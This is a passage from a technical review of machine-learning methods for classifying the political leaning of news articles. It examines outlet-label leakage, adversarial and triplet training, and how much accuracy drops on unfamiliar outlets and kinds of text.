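Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that left-labelled and right-labelled articles treat at least partisan topics differently, so a classifier could learn from something other than the topic. The study used 9,830 articles from AllSides. A language model scored how positively each article treated the people and subjects in it, from −1 to +1, and Chatterjee averaged these scores by topic.

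The analysis, called double machine learning, first predicts an article's label *Y* from the topics present, *T*. Next it predicts the sentiment *F* from the same topics. Finally, it tests whether the parts that the topics failed to predict are related:

$$Y - E[Y \mid T] = \theta\,(F - E[F \mid T]) + \text{error}$$

*Y* is 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right. If the labels depended only on an article's topics, the first subtraction would remove everything predictable about them and *θ* would be zero.

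For six of the 20 topics, how positive an article was about the topic was associated with its political leaning, both in the human labels and in all three sets of labels produced by language models. Articles that were more positive about Donald Trump or the Republican Party were more likely to be on the right. Articles that were more positive about Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare were more likely to be on the left. The three largest topics (elections, politics and presidential elections) showed no effect. This makes sense, because articles from either side can be negative about an election.

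The effects were small. In a related analysis of 1,424 articles, moving from fairly negative to fairly positive sentiment about Trump (the 25th to the 75th percentile) shifted the human label by 0.135, about a seventh of the distance from left to centre. The 95% confidence interval narrowly included zero (−0.001 to 0.270). The shifts were 0.255 and 0.316 for labels from two language models that had not been trained on this dataset.

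Chatterjee treats the human labels as experts' ratings of single articles, but AllSides labels mostly follow the outlet. The result therefore probably describes how left-rated and right-rated outlets treat the same topic, which still gives a classifier something besides the topic to learn from. Sentiment is also a crude measure of position, since an angry article about Trump's prosecution may support him. The phrases that D'Alonzo and Tegmark used to arrange newspapers from left to right provide further evidence, since they came from dozens of news topics.

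### What balancing by event does not remove

Several datasets, including the one by Baly and colleagues, come from AllSides' roundups of left, centre and right coverage of the same story. Another, NeuS, has 3,564 sets of three articles, each set about one event. If every event had exactly one article per label, a rule that used only the event would be right a third of the time.

Real collections are less balanced. *Qbias* has 10,273 articles labelled left, 7,222 labelled right and 4,252 labelled centre, but would have 7,249 of each if every story had one article from each position. A classifier could still score higher by learning which kinds of story tend to lack a centre article.

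Balancing articles by event also controls for topic only as finely as researchers define the event. Two outlets can cover the same court ruling, one focusing on the people who lost their benefits and the other on the cost to taxpayers. A classifier could learn to associate "taxpayers" with the right and apply that to any article about public spending. Balancing doesn't remove newsletter notices or other outlet cues either, because outlets print them regardless of the event.

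Balancing the events across outlets does not correct the labels either. All three outlets in BASIL covered the same 100 events, yet annotators judged only 50 of the Fox News articles to be right-leaning. The centre articles are not a neutral standard either. *Open-Domain Event Graph Induction for Mitigating Framing Bias* (2023), which uses NeuS, notes that centre outlets' reports may still contain framing bias because their editors also make choices.

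### When the choice of topic is evidence

Balancing by event removes information useful for classifying outlets, because an outlet's choice of stories can itself favour a side.

Suppose right-rated outlets devote 8% of their articles to border crime and left-rated outlets 2%. If both groups publish equally many articles, 80% of those on border crime come from the right-rated group, as in the invented table. That a single article is about border crime is therefore moderate evidence of which group published it, but no evidence of whether it is fair. In a sample of 1,000 articles from one outlet, we would expect 80 on border crime if the outlet is right-rated and 20 if it is left-rated. Chance would typically shift these counts by only about nine and four, so the count would identify the outlet's group almost with certainty if outlets within each group were alike.

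Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, tested this idea on real outlets. They used GDELT, a database that automatically records the themes and tone of news articles worldwide, and took English-language articles from 2022. For each outlet and theme, they calculated the share of articles, their average length and how often they had images or videos. A second group of features described tone and wording. The classifiers had to predict which of five labels Media Bias/Fact Check gave the outlet:

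| Features | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always "least biased") | 45.4% |
| Coverage, length and images | 63.0% |
| Tone and wording | 68.9% |
| Both groups | 72.3% |

What outlets covered and how much space they gave it was therefore informative even without tone, and combining coverage with tone worked best. The 63.0% also reflects length and images, so it does not isolate the choice of topics. However, when the researchers examined individual predictions, article counts were often among the most influential features, while length and images rarely were. For comparison with the 72.3%, Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides gave the same label to only 57% of the 293 outlets that both had rated.

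The individual predictions also show how topic counts can mislead. Themes such as cartels, kidnapping and robbery helped the classifier place Breitbart correctly on the right. But the classifier labelled The Conservative Treehouse, a right-wing site, as left-leaning, largely because the site had published many articles about hate crime. The number of articles on a theme doesn't show which position they support. Some influential themes, such as exhumation and natural disasters, have no obvious link to either side.

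Chen, Bruno and Roth (2023), in *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage*, studied a finer kind of selection, namely what outlets choose to say about the same subjects. From 1.8 million articles by 519 outlets, they collected sentences that mentioned two frequent names together, such as Donald Trump and the F.B.I. They hid both names and used a version of RoBERTa to turn the rest of each sentence into a vector. They had trained this model on Wikipedia, without political labels, to recognise whether two sentences concerned the same pair of names. For each pair, they averaged an outlet's vectors to get its profile.

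A classifier used the profiles for the 20 most frequent pairs to predict whether an outlet was left, centre or right. It was trained on outlets rated by AllSides and correctly classified 31 of 41 other outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. With ordinary RoBERTa vectors it correctly classified 28, so the special training improved the result by only three outlets. Both results are respectable, since the two organisations agreed on only 43 of the 54 outlets both had rated.

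Some pairs revealed an outlet's leaning much better than others. Left-rated and right-rated outlets differed strongly in their sentences about Trump and the F.B.I., but hardly at all in those about Joe Biden and Kamala Harris. Predictions from ten revealing pairs all matched the outlet's rating for *The New York Times* and Breitbart, but were mixed for CNN. This supports Ganguly and colleagues' doubt that an outlet has the same leaning on every topic.

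The method cannot detect stories that an outlet left out altogether. Chen, Bruno and Roth compare only subjects that all the outlets covered, because nobody has a complete list of the stories they could have run. The sentences also contain each outlet's wording, so the profiles mix the outlet's choice of facts with how it presents them.

*Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that tracks outlets' choice of topics and events separately from the tone and political leaning of their articles. A user could find that an outlet runs an unusual number of border-crime stories without assuming that each story leans right.

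## Can training make a classifier ignore the outlet?

Special training can make a classifier less dependent on the outlet, but no published method removes the dependence. Some of the largest gains in accuracy come from giving the classifier more information about the outlet.

The simplest method is to delete identifying text before training. A program can search each article for the names of its outlet and authors, and for sentences that the outlet repeats word for word in many articles, such as newsletter notices. Templates need a slightly looser search, such as one for "Update at" followed by any time. Style is much harder to remove, because changing an outlet's punctuation and the way its reporters introduce quotations would mean rewriting the article.

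Deleting cues to the outlet also doesn't change the loss function. Recognising the outlet still lowers the loss, so if the obvious cues are gone, training will favour weaker ones.

### Training against an outlet classifier

Adversarial adaptation changes the loss instead of the text. Baly and colleagues adapted it from a 2016 method for image recognition. They gave the classifier a second final layer, which tries to name the article's outlet from the same vector that the first layer uses to predict leaning. The loss becomes

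$$L = L_{leaning} - \lambda L_{outlet}$$

where *λ* sets how much the outlet matters. Suppose the model gives the correct leaning a probability of 0.6 and the correct outlet 0.5. With *λ* = 0.7, the loss is 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.03. If the vector changes so that the correct outlet gets only 0.1 and the leaning still gets 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51 − 0.7 × 2.30 = −1.10. Training therefore favours vectors that make the outlet hard to name.

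Training could raise the outlet loss simply by making the outlet layer useless. A gradient reversal layer prevents this. The program calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the outlet loss. The outlet layer's weights change accordingly, so the layer keeps getting better at identifying the outlet. Before the gradient reaches the rest of the model, the program multiplies it by −*λ*. The weights that produce the article's vector therefore change in the opposite direction, which makes the outlet harder to identify from the vector. Baly and colleagues tried values of *λ* from 0 to 1, and 0.7 worked best.

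With outlet-level labels, this method cannot fully succeed. Let *M* be the outlet, *Y* the label and *Z* the article's vector, and let *I* measure how much one variable reveals about another. If every article has its outlet's label, then *M* determines *Y*, and

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(Z;M)$$

If a vector contained no information about the outlet, the right side would be zero. The vector would then contain no information about the label either, and the classifier could only guess. About 97% of the labels in this dataset match the outlet's label, so *λ* can only set a compromise between removing information about the outlet and predicting the label.

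Even when the layer that predicts the outlet does no better than guessing, the classifier may still be using the outlet. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, give the example of a model that should predict a person's profession without using gender. Two different vectors can both give 50% accuracy on gender and 100% on profession, although one of them mixes in gender. Training may favor that one because it separates the professions by a wider margin. In experiments on four datasets, none of them news, Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training did not remove all of the unwanted information, and on most of the datasets about as much remained as in an ordinary classifier. Their proofs rest on simplifying assumptions, but the problem arises when the unwanted information is correlated with the label, and an outlet is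 very strongly correlated with its own rating.

### Learning from triplets

Baly and colleagues also tried triplet pretraining, which compares articles three at a time before the classifier learns any labels. For example:

- **Anchor:** a right-labelled article on immigration from Fox News
- **Positive:** a right-labelled article on immigration from *National Review*
- **Negative:** a left-labelled article on immigration from Fox News

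If *D* is the distance between two articles' vectors, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(D(\text{anchor}, \text{positive}) - D(\text{anchor}, \text{negative}) + \varepsilon,\ 0\big)$$

A model that mainly recognises outlets would place the two Fox News articles close together. With distances of 5 to the positive and 2 to the negative, and *ε* = 1, the loss is 4. The loss falls to zero once the positive is closer than the negative by at least *ε*, for example at distances of 2 and 4. The researchers then trained the model on the leaning labels in the usual way. This second stage doesn't penalise outlet cues, so the model could come to depend on them again to some extent.

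The negatives are a weak point. The anchor and the negative come from the same outlet but have different labels, so at least one of them must have a label that differs from the outlet's. Only 1,080 articles in the dataset have such a label. Baly and colleagues sampled 35,017 triplets, so each of those articles would have to appear at least 32 times on average. If some of the 1,080 differ only because AllSides revised the outlet's rating, their triplets teach the model to separate articles that may have the same politics.

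Both methods still improved accuracy on the 12 outlets missing from training:

| Training | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy | BERT macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.3% | 36.8% | 35.5 |
| Adversarial adaptation | 40.6% | 46.2% | 43.9 |
| Triplet pretraining | 46.4% | 51.4% | 48.3 |
| Always the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% | 19.6 |

Baly and colleagues trained each model only once, and ordinary BERT did unusually badly in their test. Kamal and colleagues got 51.6% from ordinary BERT on a different set of unfamiliar outlets, about the same as Baly and colleagues got with triplet pretraining. The methods probably help, but part of the 15-point gain may be due to ordinary BERT's unusually low score.

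The type of mistake changed more than the accuracy did. The published average distances imply that BERT put 27% of articles at the opposite end of the scale from their label after ordinary training, 5% after adversarial adaptation and 2% after triplet pretraining. One-step mistakes, between the centre and either side, rose from about 37% after ordinary training to 46% after triplet pretraining. Many articles that BERT had placed on the wrong side therefore seem to have been reclassified as "centre" instead of correctly.

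Chatterjee and Bauer found this pattern in 2026 with RoBERTa, again on unfamiliar outlets. Further training with triplets on a large news collection, together with the usual task of predicting hidden words, had these effects on left-labelled and right-labelled articles:

| Prediction | Ordinary RoBERTa | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side | 42% | 39% |
| Centre | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong side | 43% | 21% |

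Macro-F1 rose only from 34.4 to 35.6. The change might suit a news aggregator, because calling a left-wing column "right" is worse than calling it "centre", but someone counting partisan articles would miss more of them.

### Which articles belong in a triplet?

Chatterjee and Bauer matched their triplets only by leaning, so a model could lower the loss by recognising groups of outlets. Baly and colleagues used triplets of articles that share a topic, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, object that the topics are too broad, since articles on Japan's economy and on Indian troops would both count as "Asia". They also doubt that such triplets stop a model from relying on an outlet's stock phrases, such as "for the New York Times".

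Liu and colleagues therefore matched articles on the same story. They collected articles from 11 outlets and looked for pairs published within three days of each other with similar words and names. This gave about a million groups with an average of 4.3 articles each. They then used two sets of triplets with the same anchors and positives but different negatives:

| Triplets | Positive (should be closer) | Negative (should be further away) |
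|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues | Same leaning and topic, other outlet | Other leaning, same topic and outlet |
| Liu and colleagues, ideology | Same leaning and story, other outlet | Opposite leaning, same story |
| Liu and colleagues, story | Same leaning and story, other outlet | Same outlet, other story |
| Chatterjee and Bauer | Same leaning | Opposite leaning |

The story triplets directly penalise a model for grouping articles by outlet. They are more practical than the original design because they don't need articles whose label differs from their outlet's. However, they also pull articles on the same story together, which could strengthen the model's dependence on topic.

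The resulting model beat three baselines on eight of 11 tests of ideology and stance. But the AllSides test used older articles for training and newer ones for testing, without holding out any outlets, so the results don't show whether the story triplets worked as intended.

### Adding the outlet's followers

Baly and colleagues got their best result by adding the profile descriptions of the outlet's Twitter followers. They averaged the descriptions' vectors and attached the result to the article's vector just before the final layer. This raised the accuracy of BERT with triplet pretraining from 51.4% to 72.0% on the 12 unfamiliar outlets. The descriptions alone had given an accuracy of 62.7%.

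Followers' descriptions of themselves again give the classifier information about the outlet, though not in the same way as a newsletter notice. The test outlets were not in the training data, so the classifier could not have memorised them. It could only learn what followers of left-rated and right-rated outlets tend to write about themselves and apply that to a new outlet.

For a single article, however, the effect is much like distant supervision. If *a* is the article's vector and *f* the followers' vector, the final layer calculates its scores as

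$$z = W_a a + W_f f + b$$

The term *W<sub>f</sub> f* is the same for every article from an outlet. Suppose it favours right over left by 2.0 points for a conservative newspaper. A column whose text favours left by 1.5 points would still be labelled right-leaning, by a margin of 0.5. The labels would therefore mostly follow the newspaper, although the classifier could still use the text to rank the newspaper's articles from left to right.

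Baly and colleagues acknowledge that adding such information seems to contradict their aim, but argue that it complements an accurate reading of the article. That is reasonable if the goal is to make the best guess about an unknown outlet's output. The 72.0% result is weak evidence of better judgement about single articles, because the test labels hardly vary within an outlet.

### Selecting sentences

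Chun and colleagues combined the reversed gradient with a selector that gives each sentence two scores, one for how much it helps predict leaning and one for how much it helps identify the outlet. The selector passes only the 40% of sentences with the highest leaning scores to the leaning classifier.

The selector passes the outlet classifier all sentences except the 40% with the highest outlet scores. Otherwise, the classifier could rely on a single newsletter notice and never learn the subtler cues. The outlet classifier's reversed gradient flows back into the leaning scores and lowers the leaning score of any sentence that reveals the outlet. This should remove a newsletter notice from the selection but keep a sentence that argues for tax cuts.

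Keeping or dropping a sentence is a yes-or-no choice, which has no useful gradient. During training, the researchers replaced it with Gumbel-softmax, a partly random choice that varies smoothly with the score. They also trained the selector and the outlet classifier for 10 passes through the data before adding the leaning classifier. Otherwise, the leaning classifier learned too quickly for the selector to filter out the cues.

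In a stricter version, if the outlet classifier still assigns one outlet a probability of at least 80% based on the selected sentences, training pushes the leaning classifier towards equal probabilities for left, centre and right instead of towards the article's label.

The researchers then repeated their test of adding a sentence from another outlet. The flip rates below are averages of their published figures for nine outlets. HAN is the ordinary classifier on which they built the selector:

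| | HAN | Adversarial adaptation alone | Selector | Stricter selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, cues from left-rated outlets | 29% | 17% | 8% | 7% |
| Flip rate, cues from centre-rated outlets | 45% | 59% | 10% | 10% |
| Flip rate, cues from right-rated outlets | 31% | 32% | 11% | 15% |
| Accuracy on leaning | 83% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the outlet | 60% | not reported | 45% | 40% |

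Adversarial adaptation alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and did not reduce the overall flip rate, which was 35% before and 36% after. Chun and colleagues say it reduced reliance on outlets, except centre-rated ones, but their figures show a clear improvement only for cues from the left.

The selector did much better, with an overall flip rate of 10%, but part of its advantage may come simply from discarding sentences. A program that kept 40% of the sentences at random would discard the added sentence 60% of the time, which alone might lower the flip rate from 35% to about 14%. Comparing the selector with a random one would show how much it had learned about outlet cues.

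The lower accuracy is hard to interpret. Chun and colleagues used a random split, which rewards recognising the outlet, so a classifier that stopped doing so should score lower. A classifier that had lost useful political wording would also score lower, and the researchers accept that this may have happened. Their test can't distinguish between the two explanations, and it doesn't show that the selector does better on new outlets. The probe also still identified the outlet for 40% to 45% of articles, far more than it could from leaning alone.

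### Using the structure of the article

Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of style by modelling how an article is organised, which is often similar across outlets. Their model first turns each sentence into a vector and adjusts it for the sentence's position. It then compares each sentence with the headline to estimate whether the sentence is main or supporting, and attaches supporting sentences to the main ones they fit best. It predicts the article's leaning from the combined vector. The model runs several copies of this procedure, called attention heads, in parallel and averages their predictions.

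On two test sets of unfamiliar outlets, the method's macro-F1 averaged 47.5 and 52.5 over 20 training runs, compared with 41.7 and 51.3 for BERT. These averages are more dependable than figures from single runs. The gap between the two sets was five points, down from about 10 for BERT, so the results depended less on which outlets were in the test. However, the benefit was small on the second set, and BERT was ahead there by almost seven points when there were only 1,000 training articles.

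It is also unclear whether the structure caused the gain. BERT received only the first 512 tokens, while the new model could use sentences from the whole article. The new model's loss also does not discourage the use of outlet cues, so a newsletter notice could still influence the result. Giving BERT the whole article in sections would be a useful comparison.

Devatine, Muller and Braud, in *Predicting Political Orientation in News with Latent Discourse Structure*, split sentences into smaller units, roughly clauses, and trained a model to learn how the units relate. According to the comparison by Kamal and colleagues, this model reached 54.4% accuracy on unfamiliar outlets, compared with 47.0% for the basic LSTM and about three points less than 54.4% for BERT with triplet pretraining. With whole sentences as the units, accuracy was 48.8%, so most of the improvement over the LSTM came from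 using smaller units. The method needs no information about the outlet's followers.

### Adding outside knowledge

Kamal and colleagues supplemented the article's vector with one for the outlet's Wikipedia page and one for the article's topics, which used word vectors trained on speeches from presidential debates. They multiplied the Wikipedia vector by *β* and the topic vector by 1 − *β*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. Accuracy on unfamiliar outlets rose from 51.6% with the article alone to 68.5% with the Wikipedia vector and 73.0% with both.

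They present this as a way of reducing bias towards familiar outlets, but the Wikipedia page, like the follower descriptions, is the same for every article from an outlet. The topic vector depends on the article, but with only the topics added (*β* = 0), accuracy was 50.4%, no better than with the article alone.

The 73.0% result also looks fragile. The researchers tried two ways of compressing the topic vector. At *β* = 1 that vector is multiplied by zero, so the choice should hardly matter, yet accuracy was 64.7% with one and 40.3% with the other. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the full method scored 32.3%, compared with 49.7% for DistilBERT using the article alone. Earlier, Baly and colleagues had found a smaller, mixed effect from adding Wikipedia pages to BERT with triplet pretraining. Macro-F1 rose from 48.3 to 51.2, but accuracy fell from 51.4% to 49.8%.

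### Changing the labels instead

All these methods try to compensate for labels that a classifier can predict by recognising the outlet. Boxell and colleagues avoided much of this problem by labelling each article with the party of a politician who had shared it, which makes outlet cues less useful for predicting the label. They trained RoBERTa on these labels and report that it performed well in cross-validation and in comparisons with human coders.

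In their main study, Boxell and colleagues scored more than nine million newspaper articles and followed journalists who changed employers. On average, a journalist's score moved 77% of the way from the old newspaper's average to the new one's. If the classifier had relied only on cues to the newspaper, the score would have moved 100% of the way, which the 95% confidence interval excludes. Something that stays with the journalist must therefore affect the score, though they note that it could be a writing style or a specialist subject as well as political views. The 77% could also include outlet cues, since a reporter who changes newspapers also adopts a new style guide.

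## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar outlets and kinds of text?

Classifiers that do well on texts from the dataset they were trained on often do little better than guessing on other datasets. When Volf and Simko trained classifiers on one dataset with a centre class, the average F1 was 71 to 81 on new texts from that dataset and 36 to 46 on the other datasets. Training on nine datasets at once narrowed the gap but did not close it. The datasets differ in both outlets and kinds of text, so these scores do not show how much of the loss comes from each.

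### Twelve datasets

Volf and Simko collected twelve public datasets of English texts on American politics:

| Texts | Datasets | Where the labels come from | Centre class |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7 | AllSides | In six of the seven |
| Tweets by politicians | 1 | The author's party | No |
| Descriptions of podcast episodes | 1 | The podcast's known leaning | No |
| Passages from party platforms | 1 | The party | No |
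| Statements written by GPT-4 | 2 | GPT-4, which wrote each statement with its label | In one of the two |

The tweets average 18 words, while the articles in Baly and colleagues' dataset, one of the seven, average almost 1,100.

In a single-dataset design, the researchers trained a classifier on up to 2,000 texts from one of these datasets and tested it on the other eleven. In an all-but-one design, they trained it on eleven datasets and tested it on the twelfth. They compared BERT, RoBERTa, the newer, related DeBERTa, and POLITICS, the version of RoBERTa that Liu and colleagues had trained further on news.

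### Training on a single dataset

These are the average F1 scores for classifiers trained on a dataset with a centre class:

| Model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.3 | 37.9 |
| RoBERTa | 74.6 | 36.1 |
| DeBERTa | 73.5 | 38.9 |
| POLITICS | 81.1 | 46.4 |

Guessing evenly among three classes gives an F1 of about 33 when the test set contains all three in equal numbers. Five of the datasets have no centre texts, however. There, half of the "left" guesses would be right, and they would find a third of the left-leaning texts, so the F1 would be

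$$\frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.40$$

Guessing would average about 36 across the eleven other datasets. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored at most three points higher, so almost nothing they had learned carried over to those datasets.

POLITICS did better, but it had probably processed many of the articles in one of the seven news datasets before Volf and Simko tested it, because Liu and colleagues built both the model and that dataset.

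A high score on familiar texts can be misleading. BERT trained on podcast descriptions scored 99.5 on descriptions from the same dataset but 43.4 on the other datasets, where guessing between left and right would give 50. Every episode has its podcast's label, and podcasts tend to repeat the same wording in each description, so BERT had probably learned to recognise the podcasts.

Volf and Simko also tested nine classifiers published by other people. One of them, trained on 612 GPT-4 statements averaging 11 words, scored 82 on those statements. On five of the seven news datasets it scored between 16 and 18, about what a program would get by giving every article the same label.

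### Training on all but one

When trained on all but one dataset and tested on the omitted one, BERT had an average F1 of 49, RoBERTa 52, DeBERTa 53 and POLITICS 61. The researchers then took up to 10,000 texts from each dataset and adjusted the training settings, which raised POLITICS to 64. A larger version of DeBERTa reached 66, the best average.

The gain may come from the variety of the training texts or from their much larger number, since training used nine samples of up to 2,000 texts each instead of one. Volf and Simko did not train on the same number of texts from a single dataset, which would have separated the two effects.

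The larger DeBERTa's average of 66 also combines easy and hard tests. The model averaged 82 on the five datasets without a centre class and 50 on the five with one, while POLITICS averaged 74 and 54. On the five news datasets in this design, POLITICS averaged 59 and the larger DeBERTa 56, so the larger DeBERTa was not the best choice for news despite having the best overall average.

Volf and Simko finally trained both models on all ten datasets with the same settings. Comparing the two sets of scores shows what it cost POLITICS to have no training texts from a dataset:

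| Dataset | F1 when omitted | F1 when included | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baly and colleagues' articles | 63.1 | 84.6 | 21.5 |
| Liu and colleagues' articles | 60.6 | 89.2 | 28.6 |
| CommonCrawl news articles | 58.0 | 85.1 | 27.1 |
| *Qbias* | 42.9 | 51.0 | 8.1 |
| News articles without a centre class | 72.7 | 91.1 | 18.4 |
| Podcast descriptions | 79.1 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| Politicians' tweets | 62.0 | 76.2 | 14.2 |
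| Party platforms | 70.0 | 77.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 statements with a centre class | 45.9 | 84.2 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4 statements without a centre class | 86.5 | 97.5 | 11.0 |

For most of the news datasets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered its score by between 18 and 29 points. The drop was smaller for *Qbias*, but only because its score was low even when it was in the training data. Its texts average 66 words, which may be too few to reveal a leaning. A low score on an omitted dataset therefore isn't always due to unfamiliarity.

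The difference was largest for the GPT-4 statements with a centre class. GPT-4 may have applied the "centre" label differently from AllSides, in which case even a good classifier would score lower until it had examples of GPT-4's labels.

### Is an omitted dataset really new?

The dataset left out of training can still contain outlets the classifier has seen. All seven news datasets take their labels from AllSides, and several include the same large outlets. A classifier could learn to recognise Fox News in one dataset and use this to label Fox News articles in another. The all-but-one design therefore doesn't test only on unseen outlets, as Baly and colleagues' experiment did, and accuracy could fall further on entirely new outlets.

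The two datasets that largely duplicate each other also share articles with Baly and colleagues' dataset, which Volf and Simko found contained about 42% of one and 50% of the other. They excluded these two datasets from the all-but-one design but kept them in the single-dataset design, so some of the "other datasets" scores above partly reflect articles that the classifier had trained on. A ready-made DeBERTa classifier trained on Baly and colleagues' articles scored 75 on the dataset with 50% overlap, its best result on any dataset with a centre class. But it scored only 59 on the dataset with 42% overlap, so overlap may not fully explain the higher score.

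The researchers searched for duplicates by comparing titles. Where there were no titles, they checked whether 50 characters from the middle of one text appeared in another. This catches most copied articles, but it can also match different reports that quote the same sentence. It cannot find outlets that two datasets share.

The way the researchers chose the final version of each model also inflates the all-but-one results. They saved several versions during training and kept the one that scored highest on up to 1,000 texts from the omitted dataset, then tested it on other texts from the same dataset. Someone with an unlabelled collection of articles could not choose a version this way. Volf and Simko also adjusted the training settings to get the best score with Baly and colleagues' dataset omitted, which further inflates the 63.1 in the table.

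A test on new outlets is easier to interpret when the kind of text stays the same. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, in which a BERT classifier scored 0.94 on familiar news and 0.75 on 99 articles from two outlets absent from training. The margin of error on the second score would be more than eight points even if the articles were independent, and two outlets are too few to represent the rest.

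### From Congress to the media

In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues tested how well classifiers transfer between three kinds of political writing: speeches in Congress, articles from the left-wing site Salon and the right-wing site Townhall, and pages from the conservative wiki Conservapedia and the liberal wiki RationalWiki. Their main classifier was a logistic regression model that added up learned weights for two-word phrases.

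The scores below are AUCs. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen Republican text a higher Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic text, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

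Only the transfer from Congress to Salon and Townhall worked reasonably well. A method designed to find features common to both kinds of text raised that score from 0.67 to just 0.69. By comparison, the AUC of Boxell and colleagues' classifier fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 on unfamiliar outlets, when the test texts were still articles shared by politicians. Their model is newer and their labels are different, but the contrast suggests that a new kind of text can reduce performance more than a new outlet.

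Transfer in the opposite direction, from Salon and Townhall to Congress, was worse. Yan and colleagues point out that new phrases usually appeared in Congress first, by a median of six days, but this lag probably explains little of the difference because they always trained and tested on texts from the same year. A classifier trained on Salon and Townhall may learn only what distinguishes the two websites, which would not help it classify speeches. Hundreds of politicians speak in Congress, so a classifier trained there is more likely to learn vocabulary that a whole party shares.

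The researchers also asked whether the adaptation method had failed or the categories were different. They gradually added labelled Salon and Townhall articles to the speeches in training. Once they had added 10% of the articles, the classifier did better without the speeches. They conclude that writing for Salon and speaking as a Democrat are distinct concepts. That conclusion may be too strong for a classifier based on two-word phrases. In 2010, for example, there were about 19,000 speeches and 1,800 articles, so the speeches could have outweighed the articles.

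Transfer also depended on the topic. Yan and colleagues sorted the texts into 40 topics, trained a separate classifier on the speeches in each, and ranked the topics by how well their classifiers worked on congressional speeches. The AUC for Salon and Townhall was 0.82 on the top five topics and 0.64 on the bottom five. The top five included economic policy, health care, climate change and the Middle East, while the bottom five included abortion, parliamentary procedure and arguments about the media. Because the ranking requires only labelled speeches, a researcher could use it to choose topics before labelling any news articles.

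Changing the kind of text reduced performance only slightly when the classifier had much more text from each author. For each member of the House of Representatives, Yan and colleagues combined all the speeches into one text and all the press releases into another. A classifier trained on the speeches separated the two parties' press releases with an AUC of 0.99. The same politicians wrote both, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because a classifier trained on other members' press releases scored 0.98.

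But within each party, the estimated probability that a politician was Republican was almost unrelated to how conservatively they voted, and a member's speeches and press releases often gave quite different results. Researchers who use a classifier's confidence to measure how far left or right a text leans should check it against separate ratings.

### High scores on familiar texts

The best classifier on familiar texts is not always the best on new ones. Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*, trained 13 models to predict which parties would agree with a text. The training texts came from parliamentary speeches and from the parties' answers to an official voting guide. The researchers converted the predictions to a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), averaged them for each of 33 newspapers, and compared the averages with ratings from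 a survey. Four of the models show how much the order changed:

| Model | F1 on speeches and voting guide | Average error on newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa large | 0.84 | 0.197 |
| EuroBERT 610m | 0.79 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| GBERT large | 0.73 | 0.196 |

EuroBERT did well on familiar texts but had the largest newspaper error of all 13 models, while Gemma had the smallest. These errors are based on each newspaper's average over many articles, so mistakes to the left and right can cancel out, and a model could place a newspaper correctly while misjudging many of its articles.

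Schneider and colleagues also took the three models that did best on familiar texts and tested them on tweets by members of parliament. Accuracy was between 50% and 65% on short tweets but above 80% on those with at least 50 words. Some of the loss on social media may therefore come from the shortness of the texts, which would be hard to classify even for a model trained on tweets.

Nunez Martinez, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Transparency and Accuracy*, asked whether simple rules would transfer better than a neural network. Their rule-based program finds the adjectives and verbs that refer to each noun, such as "Trump" or "vaccine", and averages how positive they are. It compares these scores with typical scores for the left, centre and right, and chooses the closest match. The neural network could use any pattern in the words.

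The researchers collected 30,000 articles from eight outlets, with strongly partisan sites such as Palmer Report and VDare on the two sides and outlets such as AP News in the centre, and used 80% of them to train both methods. On other articles from the same outlets, the network's F1 was between 0.91 and 0.98 for each class, while the rule-based program managed only 0.51 to 0.57. They then ran both on about 1,500 articles each from CNN and Fox News, which were not in the training data. Averaged over ten three-month periods, the predictions were:

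| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, CNN | 22% | 46% | 33% |
| Neural network, Fox News | 5% | 71% | 23% |
| Rules, CNN | 9% | 67% | 25% |
| Rules, Fox News | 10% | 57% | 33% |

(One published figure for CNN, 3%, is evidently a misprint for 30%, and the averages here use 30%.)

The network classified CNN articles as right-leaning more often than it did Fox News articles. Nunez Martinez and colleagues conclude that the rule-based program kept its performance while the network did not. But the CNN and Fox News articles were not individually labelled, so the test cannot measure how many predictions were correct. The many "centre" predictions could be correct, since Budak and colleagues found that most political news at large outlets was neutral.

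The rules also separated the two outlets about as poorly as the network did. The right share minus the left share was 11 points for CNN and 18 for Fox News with the network, and 17 and 23 with the rules, so both methods put Fox News only six or seven points further right than CNN. The rules' accuracy had less room to fall because it was already low on familiar outlets.

The researchers also looked for the words that most affected the network's predictions. "Palmer" and "Report" were among the strongest signs of a left-leaning article, and "AP" and "Associated" of a centrist one. The researchers had not removed the outlets' names before training, which probably explains much of the 0.98 score and why the network did so much worse on CNN.

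### Predicting an outlet's rating from its audience and links

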